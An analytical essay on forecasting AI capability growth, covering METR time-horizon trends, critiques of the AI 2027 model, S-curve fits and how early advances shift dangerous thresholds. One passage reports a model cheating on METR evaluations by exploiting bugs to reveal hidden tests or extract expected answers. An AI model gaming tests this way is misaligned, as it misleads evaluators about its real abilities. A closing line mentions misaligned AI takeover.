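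A new method can bring both a one-off gain and a faster rate. Epoch AI found both when reasoning models arrived, and the faster rate matters far more for a threshold many doublings away. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a larger and more recent speed-up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. If a threshold was 24 months away at the old rate, a lasting doubling of speed would bring it forward by 12 months, or by 5.5 or 16 months at the ends of the interval. On an exponential with a doubling time of seven months, a one-off gain would have to multiply capability by 3.3 to bring the threshold forward by 12 months.

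By the same arithmetic, an error in the doubling time can move a forecast more than an error in the current time horizon. With its enlarged task set, METR narrowed the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, but the upper bound was still 2.3 times the central estimate. If the true horizon were at that upper bound, every later threshold would be 1.2 doublings closer, or 4.3 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the number of doublings left. If the true doubling time were seven months instead of 3.6, a threshold twelve doublings away would arrive 41 months later.

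### The choice of scale

The time gained also avoids Lewis's objection that there is no good scale for AI capability.

Let y = g(C) be any other scale that ranks AI systems in the same order as C. A small step dC has the size g′(C) × dC on the new scale. The field's speed on the new scale is g′(C) × f(C). Dividing the step by the speed gives the time it takes, and the factor g′(C) cancels:

dy/(dy/dt) = dC/f(C)

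Every small step takes as long as before, so the time gained is the same. The table shows one AI field and one advance on four scales. On the first, capability starts at 1 and doubles every 3.6 months, and the advance raises it by 10%.

| Scale | Shape of progress | Apparent size of the gain | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 10% | 15 days |
| C² | Exponential, doubling every 1.8 months | 21% | 15 days |
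| log₂ C | Straight line | 0.14 units | 15 days |
| 1/(20 − log₂ C) | Hyperbolic, infinite after 72 months | 0.7% | 15 days |

The last row has the most dramatic curve but the smallest percentage. The curve goes to infinity when C reaches about a million, which on the first scale is an ordinary point on an exponential. A curve that shoots up to infinity may therefore reflect only the choice of axis.

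The same percentage gain can represent very different amounts of progress on different scales. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 10% gain from GPT-5's score of 150 is 15 points, three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A 10% gain in the time horizon equals about 17 days of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues derived from their index. Anyone who calls an advance small should therefore give its size in days or months of the field's ordinary progress.

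"10% faster" means the field now covers in ten months what used to take eleven. It means the same on every scale because it compares two stretches of time.

Changing the scale doesn't help when an advance improves only some abilities. A trick that only makes models better at mathematics may bring forward the date they reach a mathematics threshold by a year without changing when they reach a hacking threshold.

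### A model in which the starting level hardly seems to matter

The forecast published with *AI 2027* seems to break the rule that a higher level brings the date forward by a fixed amount. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its forecast modeled when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and extended it to the level the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need. In about 40% to 45% of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

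In June 2025 a computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. If the first doubling takes T₀, then n doublings take

T₀ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = T₀ × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so the total time for n doublings approaches 10 × T₀. With the model's central estimate of 4.5 months for T₀, infinitely many doublings would take 45 months.

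| Time horizon | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| 256 hours | 10 | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 262,144 hours | 20 | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| 275 billion hours | 40 | 180 months | 44.3 months |

The formula for the limit does not include the starting horizon. As titotal pointed out, someone could start the model at a nanosecond, set the threshold at a trillion years and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The curve does cross that threshold, about an hour and a half before it reaches infinity. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035. The median could move because many of the simulated futures used an exponential,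 on which the lower start adds 36 doublings, or more than thirteen years at 4.5 months each.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but argues that the test lowers the starting horizon without adjusting the doubling time to match. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a field with a much lower horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. Lowering the starting horizon should therefore move the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

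Under the condition dC/dt = f(C), the rate of progress depends only on the current level of capability, so the starting level can make a large difference to the arrival date. If each earlier doubling took longer in the same proportion, a field at one millisecond would need about 26 years to reach 15 minutes, while a field at 15 nanoseconds would need about 159 years.

The two approaches also give different results for small gains. Suppose an advance immediately doubles the horizon from 15 to 30 minutes, and the threshold is 256 hours. Under the modellers' rule, the field skips its next doubling, the slowest one ahead of it, and saves 4.5 months. In a simulation that changes only the starting horizon, the next doubling still takes 4.5 months, and the field instead skips its last and fastest doubling, which saves only 1.7 months. The modellers' rule makes more sense for a real advance. If more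 capable systems are easier to improve, an advance should not reset the pace to that of a less capable field.

If the rule holds, the curve is the hyperbolic one with a ≈ 0.15. By the time-gained formula, a 10% gain at the start then saves 20 days, close to the 19 days it would save on an exponential with the same initial doubling time.

As the AI Futures Project explained, an AI has an infinite time horizon if it succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length that people can do. A system with limited ability could do that, so a curve that goes to infinity on the time-horizon scale could stay finite on another scale.

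The reply answers the point about nanoseconds but not a more serious criticism. titotal also objected that the original model fixed the reduction at 10% without convincingly justifying the figure or allowing for uncertainty in it. The limit is T₀ divided by this fraction, so a small change in the fraction moves the date a long way. The modellers later took 8% as their central estimate, which moves the limit from 45 to 56 months if T₀ stays the same. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, also compared how hard doublings felt at different task lengths. Comparing hours with weeks gave a reduction of about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%, which correspond to limits of 64 and 15 months. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that Lifland's intuitions were not very strong evidence, though little else was available.

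Corrections to the model moved the date much further than a plausible one-off gain would. Fixing a mistake in how the code estimated AI's contribution to research made the median arrival date nine months later. Together, all the corrections and improvements moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's assumptions, and cut the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. On an exponential that doubles every 4.5 months, this 27-month delay equals a 64-fold drop in capability. The AI Futures Project still expects superexponential growth in the time horizon, mainly for conceptual reasons.

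titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's time horizons to show how little the data settled. Both fit the data closely, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other predicted a horizon of a few months. A 10% gain made at the end of the data would put progress ahead by nearly the same number of days on either curve, because both have to match the pace of progress at that point.

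## Telling an S-curve from an exponential while it is still rising

An S-curve and an exponential can fit the same past data closely, but only the S-curve levels off. For dangerous capabilities, this difference matters more than any early gain, because an S-curve never reaches a threshold above its ceiling. However, the ceiling has almost no effect on the data until progress has come a long way towards it.

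### How early data hide the ceiling

Take a logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling, and an exponential with the same starting level and the same early doubling time. Let p be the logistic curve's current level as a share of its ceiling. The formulas for the two curves then give

logistic level / exponential level = 1 − p

A curve at 10% of its ceiling is therefore 10% below the exponential. The table assumes an early doubling time of 3.6 months.

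| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential level divided by logistic level | Time from the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 24 months before |
| 10% | 1.11 | 11 months before |
| 25% | 1.33 | 6 months before |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 80% | 5 | 7 months after |
| 90% | 10 | 11 months after |

At the inflection point of a logistic S-curve, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its early value, and only one more doubling is possible. Yet an exponential that matches the curve's early growth is only twice as high as the S-curve at that point.

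In practice the bend is even harder to see. Forecasters don't know the early doubling time, so they fit a straight line to all the points on a logarithmic chart, and the bend makes that line less steep, which keeps it closer to the points. If the data are evenly spaced over ten early doubling times before the inflection point, the best line ends only 39% above the true curve, and its doubling time is about 8% longer than the early one. That 39% gap is well within METR's margin of error for a single model, which has historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

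The same formula shows why early data can't determine the ceiling. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 24 hours. If that is 5% below the exponential, the ceiling is 24/0.05, or 480 hours. If it is 10% below, the ceiling is 240 hours, and if it is 50% below, 48 hours. If it is slightly above, the formula implies no ceiling. One noisy measurement is compatible with all of these. METR gives this sensitivity to small differences in the data as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons. It also says it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

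### Errors that could bend the curve

In a November 2026 robustness check, ErnestScribbler quantified several errors in the human completion times used to calculate each horizon. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

A systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. An error can hide a bend or create a false one only if it changes with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true growth would be faster.

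Fithian found that difficulty stays flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. This could also distort the shape of the growth curve, because progress seems to speed up as horizons pass through that range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time, so the flat stretch can't explain rapid growth from two hours upwards.

Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some attempts, the model exploited bugs to reveal hidden tests or extract source code containing the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

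### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the levelling-off might already have begun. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had considered a sigmoid, another name for an S-curve, but had reported an inflection point far in the future. The Pennsylvania team fitted

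h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is a model's release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. On this reading, the rapid gains since the first reasoning model in September 2024 belong to the nearly straight middle of the S.

The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These figures only make sense in minutes squared, because in hours squared the sigmoid's typical error would be about five hours, longer than any horizon in the data. The typical error is therefore about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

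The comparison favours the sigmoid in several ways. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid that minimised this error, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Measuring error in minutes also gives the older models almost no weight. A curve that put GPT-2's horizon at zero would miss by only two seconds, yet a doubling from two seconds to four is as much evidence of exponential growth as one from two hours to four. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, which helps it because they scored both curves on the same data used to fit them. They acknowledged that all their fits were in-sample and that the comparison wasn't fair.

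Epoch AI avoided the last problem in its comparison of growth curves by fitting each one to earlier models and scoring it on later ones, mainly those released within the next six months. But none of its eight candidates was an S-curve, so a slowdown could have shown up only as a kink in a straight line or as a flatter line for reasoning models.

### Base models multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues knew that a good fit to past data couldn't settle the matter, so they also offered an explanation. They split each model's ability into two parts:

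h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is what the model can do without extended reasoning. "Reasoning" is the extra ability it gains from being trained to work through problems at length, and is zero for models without that training. Both depend on the release date. The two parts multiply because reasoning adds little to a weak base model but makes a good one much more useful.

The team tried three curve shapes for the two parts, base models and reasoning. S-curves fit best, with a squared error of 204, compared with 512 for splines (flexible curves) and 2,875 for exponentials. In the S-curve version, the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

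The paper supports this picture with a theorem about k S-curves multiplied together, with their inflection points a distance α apart, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time. Each S-curve grows at a percentage rate of nearly 1 per unit of time well before its inflection point and nearly 0 well after it. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add up. The product therefore grows at a rate of about k at first, then k − 1, and so on down to zero. The theorem proves bounds for each stage:

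- Up to x = 0, f is within a factor of five of an exponential with growth rate k.
- From x = 0 to x = kα, f is roughly exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²), which keeps rising but by a smaller and smaller percentage.
- After x = kα, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

With three S-curves, the doubling time rises to one and a half times its original length after the first levels off, and to three times its original length after the second. Growth stops after the third levels off. Over a short period, the middle stage can easily be mistaken for an exponential.

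The theorem explains how staggered S-curves can look exponential for a while, but not why the time horizon in METR's data began doubling faster in 2024, after reasoning models arrived. In the kind of product the theorem describes, the percentage growth rate can only fall. The fitted model can produce the speed-up because reasoning enters as 1 + γ₂ · reasoning, which adds almost nothing at first and then a burst of growth.

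Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and offered their result as an alternative, not a definitive rebuttal. They said that the multiplication needed much more validation, and that splitting progress into two parts left out data quality, model design and methods that companies keep private. A new breakthrough as large as reasoning would keep growth going, and they left it to others to judge whether one was coming. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, added a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. It still said that the data do not support exponential growth, which is a stronger claim than the analysis supports, because the analysis shows only that 15 models were too few to tell the two curves apart.

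### What happened next

The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of about two hours, so a sigmoid with its inflection point at that time would level off at twice that, around four hours. METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was above four hours, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out that ceiling.

By November 2026 the answer was much clearer. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table compares these results with what different curves would have predicted. The two exponentials start from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025.

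| Curve | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025 | below about 4 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | about 10 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | about 44 hours |
| METR's measurement | up to 27 hours |

The S-curve was too low by a factor of nearly seven, and the seven-month exponential it was meant to correct was also too low. METR changed its tasks in the meantime because the old set became unreliable above 16 hours, but the known errors are too small to explain a factor of nearly seven.

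The two-part model does a little better because it predicted no slowdown until the middle of 2026. It followed METR's old trend until July, which implies a horizon of six or seven hours by then. If base models had nearly levelled off, as the paper claimed, horizons could at most have doubled again, to about 13 hours, which is half METR's figure.

Estimates of the doubling time have also fallen, whereas they would rise on an S-curve past its inflection point. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days.

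Forecasters who expected faster growth made mistakes too. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, more than three times GPT-5's horizon. In 2026 a METR employee guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure was about two doublings short of that.

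### A flat curve that started falling again

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, and they seemed at first to support the idea that base models had levelled off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted little difference between the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

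*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of text typically rose by 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. The break came in the same month as the Pennsylvania paper, which had described base models as having plateaued.

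One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the average over the whole period, roughly 0.05 a year, would be the best guide to the underlying pace, and the fall since February would be a burst that ends when the backlog runs out. Testing this requires results from later models.

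The break may also be partly an artefact of measurement. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the way OpenAI measured loss had produced the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested on only a small amount of text. Another concern was that the figures might not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces.

Loss also misses a large part of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gave their capability scores as 127 and 149.

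Broader measures don't show the 2026 break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that OpenAI's losses depart from their earlier trend, while the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index do not. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. For now, the loss data are better evidence that a flat curve can start moving again than that AI progress as a whole has become seven times faster.

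### How long an unexplained trend lasts

In May 2026 Scott Alexander answered the Pennsylvania paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He agreed that every exponential must level off eventually, but said nobody can tell from this when it will. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to flatten out, but in many countries they kept falling. Year after year, forecasters expected solar installations to level off, but they kept growing. Alexander's favourite example was the sigmoid fitted to METR's data, because the next model released after the analysis did not fit the curve.

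These examples show that people can call a turn too early, but Alexander picked them for that reason. He didn't count the times when forecasters called a turn correctly or extrapolated an exponential for too long. The essay's chart shows that airspeed records stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, so anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have been wrong.

Alexander's main argument was about what to expect when nobody understands the process behind a trend. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. To see where it comes from, suppose someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend has lasted T years so far, its total life is T/u. It will last more than another s years only if u is less than T/(T + s),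 so

chance that it ends within s years = 1 − T/(T + s)

When s equals T, the chance is one half. Alexander dated the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it would end within two years was therefore 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

This formula assumes that lifetimes follow a particular Pareto distribution, and Alexander wasn't sure what that assumption meant for AI. Other Pareto distributions raise the fraction 7/9 to a power other than one. With a power of one half, the chance of an end within two years is 12%, and with a power of two it is 40%. If the risk of ending is the same every year, the trend's age doesn't help us predict how much longer it will last. If the risk rises with age, the rule is badly wrong. For example, it would give an 80-year-old even odds of reaching 160.

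The answer also depends on which trend we consider. Alexander wrote that a trend's age should be measured from its last change. The faster growth in capabilities began around the release of the first reasoning model in September 2024, so in May 2026 it was about 20 months old. The same formula then gives a 55% chance that the trend will change within two years. Progress could either speed up or slow down. For example, when the slow trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss ended, loss began to fall faster.

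Lindy's law is a fallback for people with no explanation, and Alexander said that understanding the process is better. He challenged anyone who expects AI to stop short of a dangerous level either to offer a model of why it will stop or to explain why Lindy's law shouldn't apply. A sceptic could answer that companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because it used little computing power at first, but that this will get harder once it takes up a large share of their budgets. Growth in the time horizon should then slow. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, but the sceptic's prediction can be tested and is backed by a reason, which a fitted sigmoid doesn't provide.

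### Benchmarks and work inside companies

Sceptics have a better case when they question what the rising curve measures. Naam found that extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google reported for their own work, a gap of a little over five doublings. If that gap stays constant and horizons double every 3.6 months, real work follows the same exponential as the benchmarks, about a year and a half later.

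If the gap grows, real work is on a slower curve, and the delay is longer for more distant thresholds. Naam argued that the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success, which grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. That would be a serious problem for dating a dangerous threshold from benchmarks. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, so slow growth over that period is weak evidence about the long run.

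Some of the gap also comes from the extrapolation. Naam compared an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September with internal figures of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, all at 80% success. METR's measured horizons in November reached 27 hours, but at only 50% success. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% are four to six times shorter, which would put METR's measurement at roughly 5 to 7 hours at 80%. The extrapolation was too high, but OpenAI's internal figure is still about 22 to 34 times shorter than METR's adjusted measurement, compared with 133 times shorter than the extrapolated horizon.

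METR's own tests point to the same weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged a similar gap in its own data.

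Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so AI may keep improving exponentially at coding and mathematics while its judgment improves on a slower or later curve. When a dangerous capability arrives then depends on which skills it requires. Finding flaws in software takes mostly checkable skills, but running a research programme also takes the judgment to choose what to work on.

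### When one S-curve follows another

Even if each method levels off, the field can keep advancing by moving to a new one. Alexander's airspeed chart covers three or four generations of technology, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Each improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The airspeed record stopped rising when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. In AI, reasoning training became the main source of OpenAI's gains while its pretraining stood still.

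The time gained from an early advance on one curve may not carry over to the next. Suppose one method starts at 1, initially doubles every six months and has a ceiling of 100. A second method then multiplies the first method's level by a factor that also doubles every six months. The threshold is 1,000, and an early trick raises the first method's starting level by 10%.

| When the second method starts | How much sooner the threshold arrives |
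|---|---|
| When the first method reaches 50 | 25 days |
| After five years, whatever the first has achieved | less than 6 hours |

If the second method starts once the first is good enough, the early trick brings all later progress forward by 25 days, just as it would on a single curve. If the second method starts at a time that doesn't depend on the first, the lead almost disappears, because after five years the first method is close to its ceiling with or without the trick. If the second method replaces the first, as jets replaced propellers in the speed records, the lead disappears completely. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, when propeller aircraft were still getting much faster, so slightly better propellers would probably not have brought jets any sooner.

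The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models had to wait for better base models. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reward, and this suggests a minimum level of capability. But loss data from OpenAI show that GPT-4, from March 2023, was close to the base models behind OpenAI's later reasoning systems. If GPT-4 was already good enough, the first reasoning model came 18 months after the minimum had been reached, and a better base model in early 2023 would have done little to bring it forward.

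Differences between companies also suggest that capability alone didn't determine when progress sped up. Responding to METR's 2026 study of Anthropic, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the field as a whole didn't become four times faster. Nostalgebraist suspected that both speed-ups came from scaling up reasoning training. If so, Anthropic started on the new curve about a year after OpenAI, despite having competitive models, for reasons other than the capability level it had reached. This explanation is disputed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reported METR's view that AI's contribution to research is probably the main reason Anthropic's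 faster pace has continued.

A burst of progress on a new curve can make later thresholds arrive sooner, even after that curve flattens. Suppose reasoning training makes horizons double every 3.6 months for two years, and they then go back to doubling every seven months. Horizons end up about nine times longer than they would have been, and every later threshold on the slower trend arrives about 23 months sooner. That lead lasts only if later progress builds on the abilities already gained.

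## Why an early gain can shrink before the deadline

A one-off gain brings every later threshold forward by the same number of days if the speed of progress depends only on the current capability level. In practice, it also depends on how many chips, researchers and dollars the field has, and much of that supply grows independently of AI progress. A chip factory takes years to build, and a better training method doesn't make it open sooner. Part of an early gain can therefore disappear before the deadline.

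### The research-output equation

Economists describe the output of research with an equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A is the efficiency of AI methods, so if A doubles, developers need half as many operations to train a model of the same ability. E stands for research inputs, which are the people, computing power and money used to develop new methods.

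The exponent λ sets how much faster research goes when inputs grow. If λ is 1, doubling the inputs doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the speed by only 41%, perhaps because many of the extra people work on the same ideas.

The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. If β is 0, every doubling takes the same amount, and with fixed inputs A grows exponentially. If β is 1, each doubling takes twice as much as the last, and with fixed inputs A's percentage growth rate keeps falling. If β is negative, ideas get easier to find, and A grows hyperbolically.

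Progress can stay exponential even as ideas get harder to find, provided that the inputs also grow exponentially. The growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times that of E. So a straight line on a logarithmic chart may only reflect an exponentially growing supply of chips and researchers, and doesn't prove that better methods speed up the search for the next ones.

### How a lead shrinks

Suppose E follows a fixed schedule that AI progress can't change. Dividing the equation by A^(1−β) and integrating from now until the arrival date gives

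(T^β − A₀^β)/β = c · ∫ E^λ dt

where T is the threshold, A₀ is the current level and c is a constant. (If β is 0, the left side becomes ln(T/A₀).) The left side is the amount of research needed to get from the current level to the threshold. The right side is the amount the field does before it arrives.

A one-off gain raises A₀ and so removes a fixed amount of research from the total. The field still does today's research today. What it skips is the last stretch before the threshold, when it has more people and chips and gets through the same amount faster. For a small gain,

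time gained at the deadline ≈ time gained now × (E^λ now / E^λ at the deadline)

"Time gained now" is how long today's field would have taken to make the same progress. If E^λ doubles every year, a gain of 30 days now shrinks to about 15 days at a deadline one year away, 7.5 days at two years and less than a day at five.

Tunnelling works the same way. Suppose a crew doubles in size every year, and on the first day it finds a natural cave that saves it 30 days of digging. The tunnel will open less than 30 days early, because the time saved at the end is only what the final, much larger crew would have needed to dig the length of the cave.

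The exponent β does not appear in the ratio. It affects how many days a 10% gain is worth at the start, but how fast that number shrinks depends only on the inputs and λ. If the inputs quadruple every year and λ is 0.5, E^λ doubles every year, as in the example.

The table uses the earlier example of a level that starts at 1 and doubles every year, with a 10% gain at the start. In the last column, the growth comes from inputs on a fixed schedule, with β = 1 and E^λ doubling every year.

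| Threshold | Arrival without the gain | Time gained if speed depends only on the level | Time gained if inputs follow a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Year 1 | 50 days | 27 days |
| 4 | Year 2 | 50 days | 13 days |
| 32 | Year 5 | 50 days | 1.6 days |
| 1,024 | Year 10 | 50 days | 74 minutes |

Without the gain, both columns describe the same curve, so a forecaster can't work out which column applies from past levels alone, however precise the record, and has to know what drives the growth. In the last column, the head start of 0.1 stays the same size, so after ten years the field is at 1,024.1 instead of 1,024.

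### A bound on the time gained

Real inputs depend partly on AI progress. We can still bound the time gained without an equation for any of them, as long as having more of one input never slows the growth of another.

Suppose capability jumps overnight to the level it would otherwise have reached a year from now, while chips, money and people stay at this year's levels. If everything is growing in the ordinary world, where the jump doesn't happen, then the boosted world starts with at least as much of everything as the ordinary world has today, and no more of anything than the ordinary world will have in a year.

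The boosted world can't overtake next year's world, because some input would have to overtake first. When that input drew level, the boosted world would have the same amount of it and no more of anything else, so the input couldn't grow faster there and pull ahead. For the same reason, the ordinary world can't overtake the boosted one.

The boosted world reaches any given threshold between zero and one year earlier than the ordinary world. The gain is a full year when the speed of progress depends only on the capability level, and it approaches zero when inputs follow a fixed schedule and the threshold is far away. Feedback from AI to its own development doesn't raise the gain above one year, because the ordinary world has the same feedback a year later.

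An early gain can shrink, or even become a delay, if it reduces other inputs to AI progress. An alarming model might lead governments to restrict chip sales, and dangerous capabilities would then arrive later than if nobody had built the model. A popular product might also take chips away from research because the company needs them to serve customers.

A push that advances capability by a year can bring the threshold forward by more than a year only if it also raises some other input, such as investment, above the level that input would have reached a year later. A product launch that puts capability one month ahead but brings in money two years early could bring the threshold forward by more than a month, and by as much as two years. The size of the technical improvement therefore doesn't determine the gain by itself. Conjecture defends its claim about chain-of-thought prompting by arguing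 that impressive models attracted investment, and that defence depends on investment having this kind of effect.

### Christiano's half a year

In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano called it "a really strong bet" that faster AI progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He thought the open question was how much slower, and found it very plausible that making AI look a year better now would bring the overall timeline forward by half a year.

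His reason was that several other processes also drive progress. Companies gradually invest more, computing improves, people train to enter the field, and others build products. AI that looks more impressive can speed all of these up, but by less than a year, because each takes time.

Half a year is in the middle of the range the bound allows, but inputs on a fixed schedule would give that figure only at one particular distance from the deadline. Another of Christiano's guesses shows that he expected the pace of later progress to respond to the early gain. If developers had built GPT-3 in 2010, he thought, AI might have reached its early-2023 level in about 2018. GPT-3 actually came out in 2020, so a ten-year lead would have shrunk to five years. He expected further scaling to go more slowly in that world, because researchers would already have used up the easy ideas and be doing bigger training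 runs.

If E^λ had doubled every year on a fixed schedule, the same ten-year jump would have brought the 2023 level forward by only about ten weeks. Christiano's guess therefore requires money and computing power to largely follow AI progress. How closely they follow it affects the answer more than the size of the original gain does.

Christiano offered no data for the half. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, shared his best guess but reported some preliminary evidence against it. The group had compared two simple accounts of technological progress:

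- An underlying trend depends only on time, and each new technology lands somewhere above or below it. A large advance is then a lucky draw, and says little about what comes later.
- No underlying trend exists. Advances of random size come at random times and add up, so a large one brings every later level closer.

On the first account, progress should slow after a large advance while the trend catches up. The group saw no such slowdown in data on AI and other technologies, which favours the second account, in which the lead lasts. The commenter stressed that the work was unpublished, the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the statistics were far from rigorous. The data also came mostly from exponential trends, so the finding might not apply to a field approaching the inflection point of an S-curve.

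The slowdown might also be too small to notice. With β = 1 and E^λ doubling every year, a 10% advance makes the percentage growth rate 9% lower than it would have been at first, and 5% lower a year later. Differences that small would not show up in a small, noisy dataset. An advance that doubled the level at once would initially halve the growth rate, so the result is more informative if the data included jumps of that size.

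### Overhangs

The case for a shrinking lead is strongest when an advance only closes an overhang, as Christiano argued RLHF did. He thought RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting were particularly poor bottlenecks for progress, because both are fairly obvious and neither takes long to develop. A field that had missed them would soon catch up, and might skip straight to more sophisticated versions.

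Hardware and spending can create overhangs too. Conjecture's post quotes a safety researcher who was sceptical of slowing AI down because chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, making it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later. Companies that hold back from large training runs can also scale up faster later, because they start from a smaller budget.

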